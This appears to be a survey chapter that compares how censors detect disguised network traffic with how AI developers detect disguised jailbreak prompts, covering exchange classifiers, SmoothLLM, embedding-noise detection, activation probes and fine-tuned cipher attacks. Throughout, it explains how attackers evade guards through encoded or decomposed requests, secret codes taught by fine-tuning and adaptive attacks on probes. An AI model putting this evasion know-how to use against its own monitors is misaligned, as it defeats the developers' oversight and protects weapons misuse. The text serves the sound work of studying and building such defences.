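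When separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer, an attacker could evade them one at a time. An exchange classifier reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. Requests scattered through a long text often become visible in the answer, because the model puts the pieces back together.

These attacks also differ from secure steganography in how the key is shared. The two prisoners agree on their key in advance, but an attacker usually has to put the key in the prompt, where the classifier can read it too. The exception is a code that relies on knowledge or reasoning ability that the model has but the smaller classifier lacks. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 protected the much larger Claude Opus 4.

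For this exchange classifier, they gave their input guard the answers as well as the prompts, without any special training. Some of the improvement may have come from its size, since the older output guard was a smaller model.

Paid attackers tested four systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

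| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (separate guards = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

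The separate guards in the table are a newer version of the 2025 design, so their refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% reported for the original. The three systems that judged prompts and answers together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate guards. This is stronger evidence for the exchange design than any single row. The comparison isn't exact, because the payments and questions changed between some rounds and the systems protected different models.

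There is less evidence for the final system. At the rate for separate guards, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method for the two-stage system that had no probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

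The reduction in computation is much clearer. The final system needs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, mainly because the probe uses almost no computation and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

These results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He outlines legislation that would cover testing and auditing.

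### Answers that anyone might need

An honest person and an attacker who send a model the same words get the same answer, apart from random variation, so reading the answers doesn't help a guard tell them apart.

Reading answers also helps when a small guard doesn't understand a disguised prompt, because the larger model's answer can reveal the hidden request. And it lets the guard judge whether an answer is too dangerous to give to anyone, without deciding whether the user is honest. This works best when few honest people need the answer, as with detailed instructions for producing a chemical weapon.

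The approach is much weaker where honest and harmful uses need the same information. An explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer repair it or an intruder exploit it. A guard that allows the explanation helps both, and one that blocks it causes the problem Bianco complained about.

Even within the restricted subjects, harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because some legitimate laboratory work closely resembles the work the guard is supposed to prevent.

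Decomposition avoids the problem of a revealing answer altogether, because each answer can be harmless in itself.

Censors face a milder version of this difficulty. An inner handshake shows that one connection is carrying another, but not whether the user is reading banned news or doing office work. A censor can respond by banning all unapproved proxies, but an AI company can't block all requests about chemistry or computer security without refusing many people who use its models for their work.

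## Provoking a reaction from suspected traffic and prompts

Active probing makes an inaccurate passive test much more useful, because a censor can connect to each suspected server and see how it reacts before blocking it. China's firewall has probed servers since at least 2011. A safety team can similarly alter a suspicious prompt slightly and see whether the model's answer changes.

### How China's firewall checked its suspicions

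In *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (2015), Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues set up their own Tor bridges abroad and connected to them from inside China. The firewall detected Tor's unusual opening message, then connected to the bridge with its own client. This client started a Tor handshake and disconnected as soon as it received a proper reply. In 2011 the probes came at 15-minute intervals, but by 2015 more than half arrived within a second.

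Probing matters most where passive detection is weak. The Tor disguise obfs3, a predecessor of obfs4, looked random from the first byte, so a passive test could only show that a connection might be obfs3. A probe that completed the obfs3 handshake confirmed that it was.

In practice, the firewall blocked Tor unevenly. From two Chinese networks, only 12% and 2% of attempts to reach undisguised Tor bridges succeeded, compared with 98% and 86% of attempts using obfs3, even though the firewall already had a probe for obfs3.

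Ensafi and colleagues counted 16,083 prober addresses, most of which appeared only once, so server owners could not simply ban them. Patterns in the packets showed, however, that a few central processes controlled the addresses.

The probes were themselves flawed imitations. The Tor probes offered only versions of the protocol that Tor had replaced in 2011. When the researchers made a bridge ignore clients that offered nothing newer, the firewall probed it but didn't block it. Another kind of probe was labeled as coming from the Chromium browser, but its TLS message looked nothing like Chromium's.

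Shadowsocks was harder to probe because its server expects a password. In *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*, Alice, Bob and colleagues (2020) recorded 51,837 probes from the firewall. After its passive test flagged a server, the firewall sent probes and checked how the server responded when they failed.

Five of the seven types of probe replayed a packet from a real user's connection, either exactly or with certain bytes changed. The other two were random data of particular lengths. The firewall sent some of the altered replays only after a server had responded to the simpler ones.

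The firewall sent random probes of 7, 8 and 9 bytes. With one encryption setting, an older version of Shadowsocks waited for more data after receiving 8 bytes but cut the connection after 9, so probes of these lengths could help reveal it. With longer probes, the same version tried to decrypt the random data and read part of the result as an address type. Only 3 of the 16 possible values were valid, so the server cut the connection immediately at least 81% of the time. One such reaction proves little, but a series of them could identify the software.

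Despite all this probing, the firewall blocked only three of the researchers' servers. Alice and colleagues suggest that officials may decide when to block, since users' reports of blocking cluster around politically sensitive dates. The probes may also have failed against the software versions used in most of the experiments, because the three blocked servers ran other versions.

### Servers that ignore strangers

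The main defence is to require a secret. An obfs4 user receives a key along with the server's address, and the server replies only if the first message proves that the sender has the key. A censor that finds the address but doesn't have the key gets no reply.

Replays need a separate defence, because a recorded message contains valid proof. A server can remember the messages it has seen and reject copies, but the firewall sometimes waited up to 570 hours before replaying one. Alice and colleagues therefore recommend putting the time in each message, so that the server can reject old messages without remembering them. They also recommend that a server react the same way to every kind of invalid message.

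Servers that help users get around censorship usually stayed silent when probed, which set them apart from most other servers. Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow (2020), in *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies*, sent 13 probes to each of 433,286 servers that had recently exchanged data with users of a university network. Six of the probes were random data of different lengths, and the other seven included a web request, a TLS greeting and a connection with no data at all. 94% of the servers sent something back to at least one of those seven, even if only an error message. Servers for five circumvention protocols, including obfs4 and Shadowsocks, never responded to any of the seven.

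That left about 26,000 servers that sent no reply, and most of the proxies among them could be identified by how they closed the connection. An obfs4 server read at least 8,192 bytes before rejecting an unknown client, because a genuine opening message could be that long. It closed the connection immediately after receiving 17 kilobytes of random data, but waited 30 to 90 seconds after any of the shorter probes. Only two of the 433,286 servers did the same, and neither was likely to be running obfs4.

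The test flagged eight servers as running a protocol used by Psiphon, and Psiphon confirmed that seven were its own. Frolov and colleagues put the false-positive rate below 0.001% for four of the five protocols. The detection rate is less certain because they had only about 20 known obfs4 servers to study, and three or fewer servers for most of the other protocols.

The exception was the proxy protocol of the messaging app Telegram, whose servers neither replied nor closed the connection. About 0.7% of the ordinary servers (3,144) did the same, so blocking every server that behaves this way would cut off many more ordinary ones. Frolov and colleagues advised other developers to copy this behaviour. Some tools instead closed the connection after a random waiting time, which was a poor disguise because most genuine servers use round numbers. For example, only 0.02% of the other servers would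 close it after 74 seconds.

How suspicious silence is depends on which servers the censor probes. When the researchers scanned 1.5 million random combinations of address and port that accepted connections, only about 1% sent back any data, largely because many firewalls accept every connection and then ignore it. But silence is rare among servers that the censor's citizens have just used, so it is more suspicious if the censor probes only those.

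The developers of four of the tools removed the telltale byte limits during 2019. According to Wu and colleagues, probe-resistant versions of Shadowsocks and similar tools went unblocked in China from September 2020 until November 2021, when the firewall began blocking random-looking connections without first confirming what they were. Better answers to probes did not prevent this blocking.

In *HTTPT*, Frolov and Wustrow (2020) proposed a proxy that blends in with ordinary secure web traffic. It can sit behind a real web server, which replies normally to strangers. Houmansadr and colleagues had also recommended running the real protocol.

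### Changing a few characters

The equivalent test for prompts relies on some disguises being fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that machine-generated strings of gibberish often stopped working as attacks after small random changes. Changing a tenth of the characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. A model can usually still answer an ordinary question that contains a few typing errors.

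SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate check classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it returns a harmless answer, which for an attack is normally a refusal.

Let α be the probability that a changed copy of an attack fails. With *N* copies, the probability that the defence works is

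P = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

where the sum runs over every *t* from *N*/2 to *N*, rounding *N*/2 up if necessary, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If α is 0.8, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. But if α is only 0.3, ten copies stop it 15% of the time, which is worse than the 30% from a single copy. Voting strengthens whichever result is already more likely, so it helps against fragile attacks and can backfire against robust ones.

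Without a defence, gibberish strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% of the time on Llama 2, both early open models. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with eight or more copies, and reduced the rate on Vicuna to 14% with two. It was less consistent against fluent prompts written by another language model. It roughly halved their success on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

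Robey and colleagues used up to 20 copies of each prompt, which takes considerable computation because the model must answer every copy in full. They mainly measured attack success rather than false alarms, but answers to honest users did become somewhat less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that uses the copies only for the vote, then answers the original prompt if the vote is favourable, avoided the loss on another test.

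Other defenses use a different kind of disturbance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that changing characters can leave a model unable to understand ordinary questions, and instead rewords prompts while keeping their meaning. Most such methods need a second model to reword prompts or judge answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that this adds computation and that the second model may need defending too.

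### Working back from the answer

Back-translation, which Wang, Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, ignores the attacker's wording. The target model first answers the prompt. A language model then reads only the answer and guesses what request would have produced it. The target model receives this guessed request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too.

The method depends on the answer revealing what the attacker wanted and on the model refusing a plain request for it. It has a better chance than SmoothLLM against a fluent cover story, because the story may leave little trace in the answer. It needs two extra steps for each prompt that the model doesn't refuse at first, one to guess the request and one to test it.

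Like SRD-GUARD's rewrites, it can also raise false alarms, because the guessed request may leave out an honest user's profession. It can miss an attack when the answer is encoded, because the second model may be unable to guess a request from it.

### Adding noise to bring back a refusal

In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (May 2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues disturb the prompt after the model has converted each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Small changes to these numbers are easier to control than changes to the text, where deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

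Attackers usually try many versions of a prompt before one works. Lin and colleagues infer that successful versions are rare and that most similar versions fail, so a small change should turn a success back into a refusal. A harmless prompt should still get an answer after such a change, because the model doesn't refuse similar prompts either.

The right noise strength is hard to find. Weak noise often has no effect and strong noise produces nonsense. In between, the strengths that bring back a refusal are mixed in with others that don't. The researchers first tried a huge number of strengths on 30 attack prompts, which took about an hour of computing per prompt. In the successful cases, the altered embeddings tended to lie close to those of a few particular tokens.

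The detector therefore starts by moving an embedding towards each of these tokens in four steps and checks the model's answer after every step. If the model never refuses, the detector tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever the output is nonsense. It flags the prompt as soon as one disturbance produces a refusal, and passes it if none does within a fixed number of tries.

Lin and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, all small and fairly old models. The detector caught 87% to 100% of successful attacks of four kinds. It caught only 52% to 68% of the fifth kind, in which a program learns persuasive strategies and writes fluent prompts. It wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of the ordinary instructions in two collections.

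They also retested SmoothLLM. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

| Test on Vicuna | No defence | SmoothLLM | Embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of gibberish strings | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Success of strings found by random changes | 89% | 68% | 11% |
| Success of prompts built from many examples | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Success of prose rewritten by another model | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Success of prose using learned strategies | 75% | 52% | 26% |
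| Accuracy on ordinary instructions | 47% | 24% | 47% |

The new method did better in every row, and SmoothLLM halved the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions. Against the learned strategies, however, the reasoning guard GuardReasoner caught more attacks than the noise detector on two of the three models and as many on the third. But it also wrongly flagged 24% of one collection of ordinary instructions and 38% of the other.

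The low false-alarm rate is impressive because each harmless prompt has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 50 tries had a 0.1% chance of causing an accidental refusal, the detector would flag about 5% of harmless prompts. But ordinary instructions are an easy test, because the detector looks for a refusal close to the prompt, and a toxicologist's legitimate question is much closer to being refused than a request for a poem.

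Most of the extra computation would go to honest users' prompts. Searches took between 3 and 18 tries on average, depending on the model, but a search that finds nothing uses every try allowed. With a limit of 50, nearly every harmless prompt would need 50 extra runs, though the first few words of each answer may be enough to recognise a refusal. An operator could reduce the number of runs by testing only suspicious prompts, as China's firewall did with servers. If a classifier that needs little computation passed on 5% of prompts for testing, the average would be about 2.5 extra runs per prompt.

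The method works less well without access to the model's embeddings. In that case, Lin and colleagues find disturbances on a smaller model, convert them back into words and try the altered prompts on the target model. This caught 56% to 71% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 76% to 83% on Gemini 2.5, depending on the kind of attack.

They also ran two of the attack programs directly against the defended models. The learned strategies' success rate on Vicuna rose modestly, from 26% to 33%, but these were existing programs rather than people determined to beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

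### Private tests on the operator's own model

The closest parallel between the two fields is the use of replays. China's firewall changed a few bytes of a recorded message and sent it again, much as SmoothLLM changes characters in a prompt and runs it again. A language model's operator has a much easier job than the firewall, which has to test a machine that belongs to someone else. That machine's owner can log the probes, look for their flaws and rewrite the server's software. The model's operator can rerun the same prompt privately as often as the budget allows, changing one thing at a time, without the user knowing.

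A positive result is weaker evidence about a prompt than about a server, though. Completing a Tor handshake shows that a server is running Tor, but refusing a disturbed prompt shows only that the prompt was close to something the model refuses, as some harmless prompts are. The test also depends on the model's safety training, since noise can't restore a refusal that the model never learned.

Developers had to redesign their servers to react consistently to every probe, but a fluent disguise resists rewording without any redesign. A well-written cover story means much the same after a paraphrase or a few spelling mistakes, so the model is likely to give much the same answer. Back-translation and embedding noise avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on a change of wording to break the disguise. But neither helps much against decomposition, because the model would answer each request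 even if the user asked plainly.

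## Detecting disguised requests inside the model

The operator of a language model can rerun a suspicious prompt and also examine the numbers the model computes while processing it.

### Who holds the key

A censor without the key to an obfs4 connection sees only ciphertext, and a cleverer censor would see the same ciphertext.

The model has to understand a disguised prompt, and the operator controls the model. If the model can interpret the prompt on first reading, everything needed to interpret it must be in the text or in the model's general knowledge. A guard that is as capable as the model, most simply the model itself, could therefore in principle interpret the prompt too if it receives the same text.

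Zhang and colleagues use this approach in self-assessment, where Claude rates its own conversations. It takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the text. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Its ratings also improve as the models improve, whereas a separate guard model can fall behind.

But a model can understand a request and still misjudge it. A cover story that persuades it to answer may also persuade it that the answer was harmless.

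The argument has two exceptions. The first is a guard that is too weak to interpret the prompt. Weaker guards are common because checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The second is a code that the attacker taught the model earlier through fine-tuning, because the prompt then doesn't contain the key.

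### A proof about weaker guards

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a guard much faster than the model it protects can fail completely. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, fixed time to solve.

To set the puzzle, someone multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

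*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without the primes, the solver has to square *r* a total of *t* times, taking the remainder at each step. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The setter can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, let *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter computes 2¹⁰ mod 40 = 24 and finds that 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. The shortcut saves little here, but if *t* is a billion and the primes are of a realistic size, the setter needs only a few thousand multiplications.

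In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker has a language model write an innocent-looking prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers it would normally sample with, much as Meteor does to hide messages. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. A guard without time to do the squarings needed to solve the puzzle can't detect that the prompt contains one. A two-stage system doesn't solve this, because nothing in the prompt would trigger the first stage to pass it on.

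The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one. It also treats innocent prompts as the output of a known language model, which gives the attacker a perfect sampler that real attackers lack. The target model is assumed to be built to find hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, and they proved only that one can exist, not that Claude or Gemini works this way.

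When attackers share a secret key with the model or know its public key, no guard with a realistic amount of computing time can detect their prompts, even if the guard is more powerful than the model. A related result for guards that reword prompts depends on watermarks (statistical marks hidden in generated text) that can survive the rewording.

Another theorem describes harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. It has little bearing on readable instructions for making a weapon.

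Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That is right if "safe" means a guarantee for every possible model, but such filters can still help on ordinary models. Anthropic's guards stopped most of the attacks in its tests. The proof also doesn't cover a guard with access to the model's internal state. Even the contrived model has to decrypt the request at some point, and such a guard might detect it then.

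### How an activation probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers, called activations, represent what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. Activation probes, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built into Anthropic's newest guard, take activations as input.

To build a simple one, developers first run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model. They save the activations from one layer, often at the last token. Next, they fit a linear classifier, which gives each number a weight and calculates a score:

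score = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The fitting process adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The developers then use a separate set of prompts to choose the threshold above which the probe flags a prompt.

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 and a constant of −1. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.9. σ(0.9) is about 0.71, which is below a threshold of 0.9, so a probe with that threshold would let this prompt through.

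The threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

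Probes might be especially useful against disguised requests because, if a model decodes the hidden request, its activations may represent that request whatever the prompt looked like.

### Codes taught through fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private copy on examples the customer uploads. An attacker can use harmless-looking examples to teach the copy a secret code. The attacker and the model then share a key, as provably secure steganography requires. Unlike a censor, the company has the trained model, so the key is somewhere on its computers.

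In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) taught seven codes to separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B. Five replaced letters with other letters or symbols, and two hid words in lines of poetry. They then tested four detectors on harmful requests written in the codes. Two of the detectors were language models, and the researchers told them to watch for codes and gave them examples.

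| Detector | Requests caught, five substitution codes | Requests caught, two poetry codes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate frontier model | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87% and 89% |
| Activation probe | 97% to 100% | 99% and 100% |

The separate model's results fit the argument about keys. It could recognise a substitution code, but it mistook requests disguised as poetry for ordinary poetry. The fine-tuned model had learned the codes and did better on the poetry, but an attacker could use the same training to make it misclassify requests.

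The researchers trained the probe on pooled activations from many fine-tuned copies, using four of the seven codes. It caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of requests in the other three, and the highest figure was for a code from a family not used in training. But a probe trained only on plain text did much worse on unfamiliar codes, and adding one family of codes to its training data greatly improved it. The model therefore probably represents decoded requests differently from plain ones, since otherwise training on plain text should have been enough.

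The test also has a serious gap, because every coded message was harmful. A detector that flagged every coded message would have scored 100%, so the probe may have learned to recognise coding instead of harm. Such a probe may be good enough for a company that sees no legitimate use for secret codes. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on copies of the model fine-tuned for harmless purposes, some of them on protein data, so it wasn't flagging all unusual text.

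Youstra and colleagues also removed the pattern that the probe had found in the activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was therefore spread across many patterns, and they warn that any single probe may miss some.

The researchers dropped two stronger codes because Llama couldn't give harmful answers in them. One was a simple version of RSA, which relies on the same kind of arithmetic as Ball's puzzle. Larger models reasoned better in code, so this limitation will probably offer less protection in the future. The researchers did not test attackers who adapted to the probe.

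### Style or intent

Probes may learn the style of known attacks rather than their intent. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. A much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data.

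The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the collection. After the researchers reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

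The probes did poorly in these results, partly because of their training data. A classifier learns whatever difference most easily separates its examples, and here the phrasing was enough to separate them. A text classifier could make the same mistake.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures the problem across 18 collections by repeatedly training on 17 and testing on the one left out. The usual tests, which mix all the collections, overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Between 28% and 44% of the features that most influenced the probes were clues to which collection a prompt came from.

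Asking the model to classify each prompt before the probe reads its internal state can help a little. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to do this and removed it before the model answered the user. Average AUC on unfamiliar collections rose by up to about four points, and results improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so they don't claim that the probe detects harm itself.

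The same doubt applies to Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, who looked for patterns in the activations of eight small models. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional array *X*, indexed by prompt *i*, token *j* and activation *k*. They then approximated each entry as

*X*(*i*, *j*, *k*) ≈ Σ *a*(*i*, *r*) *b*(*j*, *r*) *c*(*k*, *r*)

where the sum runs over 20 components *r*. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, the values of *a*(*i*, *r*), which a simple classifier can use. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, even in early layers.

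Kadali and Papalexakis infer that models encode an attacker's intent soon after they start processing a prompt. But they also write that early layers mostly capture local patterns of wording, and several of the models had no safety training. Most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, which ordinary prompts seldom do, so style could explain much of the result.

They also tried using the signal to stop attacks. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they skipped every layer whose activations suggested a jailbreak with a probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as stopped, and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used role-play or a persona. The experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar disguises because the test prompts, though new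 to the classifier, came from the same collection as its training jailbreaks and included no machine-optimised attacks.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tried harder to separate style from intent. They trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They tested the probes on several kinds of prompt missing from the training data, including very long prompts, published jailbreaks and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

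The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, with the probe selected for further tests. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a guard.

| Error on test prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
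| Published jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe failed on very long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly affects the average, which is also why whole-prompt perplexity failed. The selected probe takes a weighted average over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. In the researchers' experiments, training directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

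The stories are the closest test of a fluent disguise, and the selected probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with access to the activations, a small classifier can evidently miss cover stories that its model can follow. Kramár and colleagues got the fewest errors by using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

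### Finding the harmful passage

Labelling a whole conversation as harmful can also train a probe to flag refusals and harmless work, because the conversation may contain both. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a probe trained on over a million labelled passages. The probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, updates a running memory at each token, so earlier parts of the conversation affect the score. About half of the training conversations came from real use.

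A language model labelled each passage by answering a series of questions about it, often with much more computation than a guard could use on live traffic. The probe learned to predict the labels with little computation. This is a practical way to narrow the gap between a small guard and a large model, though the probe also learns the labeller's mistakes.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model working from the text, caught 72.7% of the passages at a threshold set in the same way.

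The probe did worse outside these long conversations. On single requests, the language models that judged only text outperformed it at low false-positive rates. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Some of these sessions were very long, so the probe had many chances to raise a false alarm.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker. With the probe added, the share of all the attacker's attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful goals with at least one such success fell from 77 to 16, out of 88. But the attacker had worked against the unguarded model and received no feedback from the probe. Attackers who adapt can disguise internal signals too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts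 blocked none of 300 adapted ones.

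## Rare attacks, false alarms and evidence from many exchanges

All the detectors discussed so far, from the firewall's bit count to activation probes, wrongly flag some legitimate items. If attacks are rare enough, these mistakes make up most of the alarms.

Let λ be the number of legitimate items for every attack, and let TPR and FPR be a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. For every attack, the detector raises an average of TPR correct alarms and λ × FPR false ones, so

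precision = TPR / (TPR + λ × FPR)

Suppose a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate items. With 1,000 legitimate items per attack, it raises two false alarms for each attack it catches, so its precision is 33%. With a million, it raises 2,000, and its precision falls to 0.05%.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps every attack but flags only 1% of the legitimate items that the first test flagged, the combined false-positive rate is 0.002%. Precision rises to 98% at λ = 1,000 but is still below 5% at λ = 1,000,000.

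The 1% false-alarm rate is realistic only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that read the same text may both flag the same harmless encoded file. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless items it received from the first, precision at λ = 1,000 would be 71% instead of 98%. Missed attacks reduce precision much less. If the second test kept the 1% rate but missed a fifth of the attacks, precision would still be 97.6%, although those attacks would get through.

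The same reasoning applies to guards. Anthropic's newest guard flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. If one exchange in a million were an attack, at most one in 500 flagged exchanges could be an attack.

### Fourteen million campus connections

In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015), Wang, Dyer and colleagues measured how often tests for disguised traffic flag genuine traffic. They collected about 14 million connections on a university campus between 2010 and 2014 and counted every alarm as false. To find out how many disguised connections the tests caught, they visited 5,000 popular websites through each of five tools.

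They began with two tests from *The Parrot is Dead*. The first looked for faulty PDF files, because StegoTorus produced them. But 43% of about 10,800 genuine PDFs on the campus network also failed the check (the paper's introduction says up to 37%). Browsers often download a large PDF in pieces, and some ordinary software writes faulty files.

The second test sent unusual requests to a web server. Only 73 of 9,320 popular websites gave the standard reply to every request, so a censor that blocked all the others would have blocked over 99% of the sites. However, only three websites gave the same set of replies as StegoTorus, so a censor that blocked only that set would have had a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Looking for one program's particular mistakes was therefore much more accurate than looking for mistakes in general. StegoTorus's programmers could have defeated this test by copying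 the most common set of replies, which 845 of the websites shared, including five of the 100 most popular.

Many honest prompts are strange in some way, but few share the oddities of a known attack. A guard that checks only for known attacks will therefore raise few false alarms, but it will miss new kinds of attack.

Wang and colleagues also designed tests for the disguises that came with Tor. To detect obfs3 and obfs4, they divided the first packet into blocks of eight bytes, measured how varied the bytes in each block were, and compared the results with random data. They also required the packet to be at least 149 bytes long, the minimum for an opening obfs4 message. Without the length requirement, the test flagged about 23% of TLS connections.

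Their test for format-transforming encryption examined the web address in the first request. The tool's addresses had an unusually even mix of characters and were always 239 bytes long. The mix of characters alone wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine addresses, and length alone about 15%. Together, the two tests wrongly flagged only 264 of the 10 million addresses, compared with about 60,000 (0.6%) if their errors had been independent. Two tests can therefore also produce fewer false alarms together than independence would suggest, if they seldom wrongly flag the same items.

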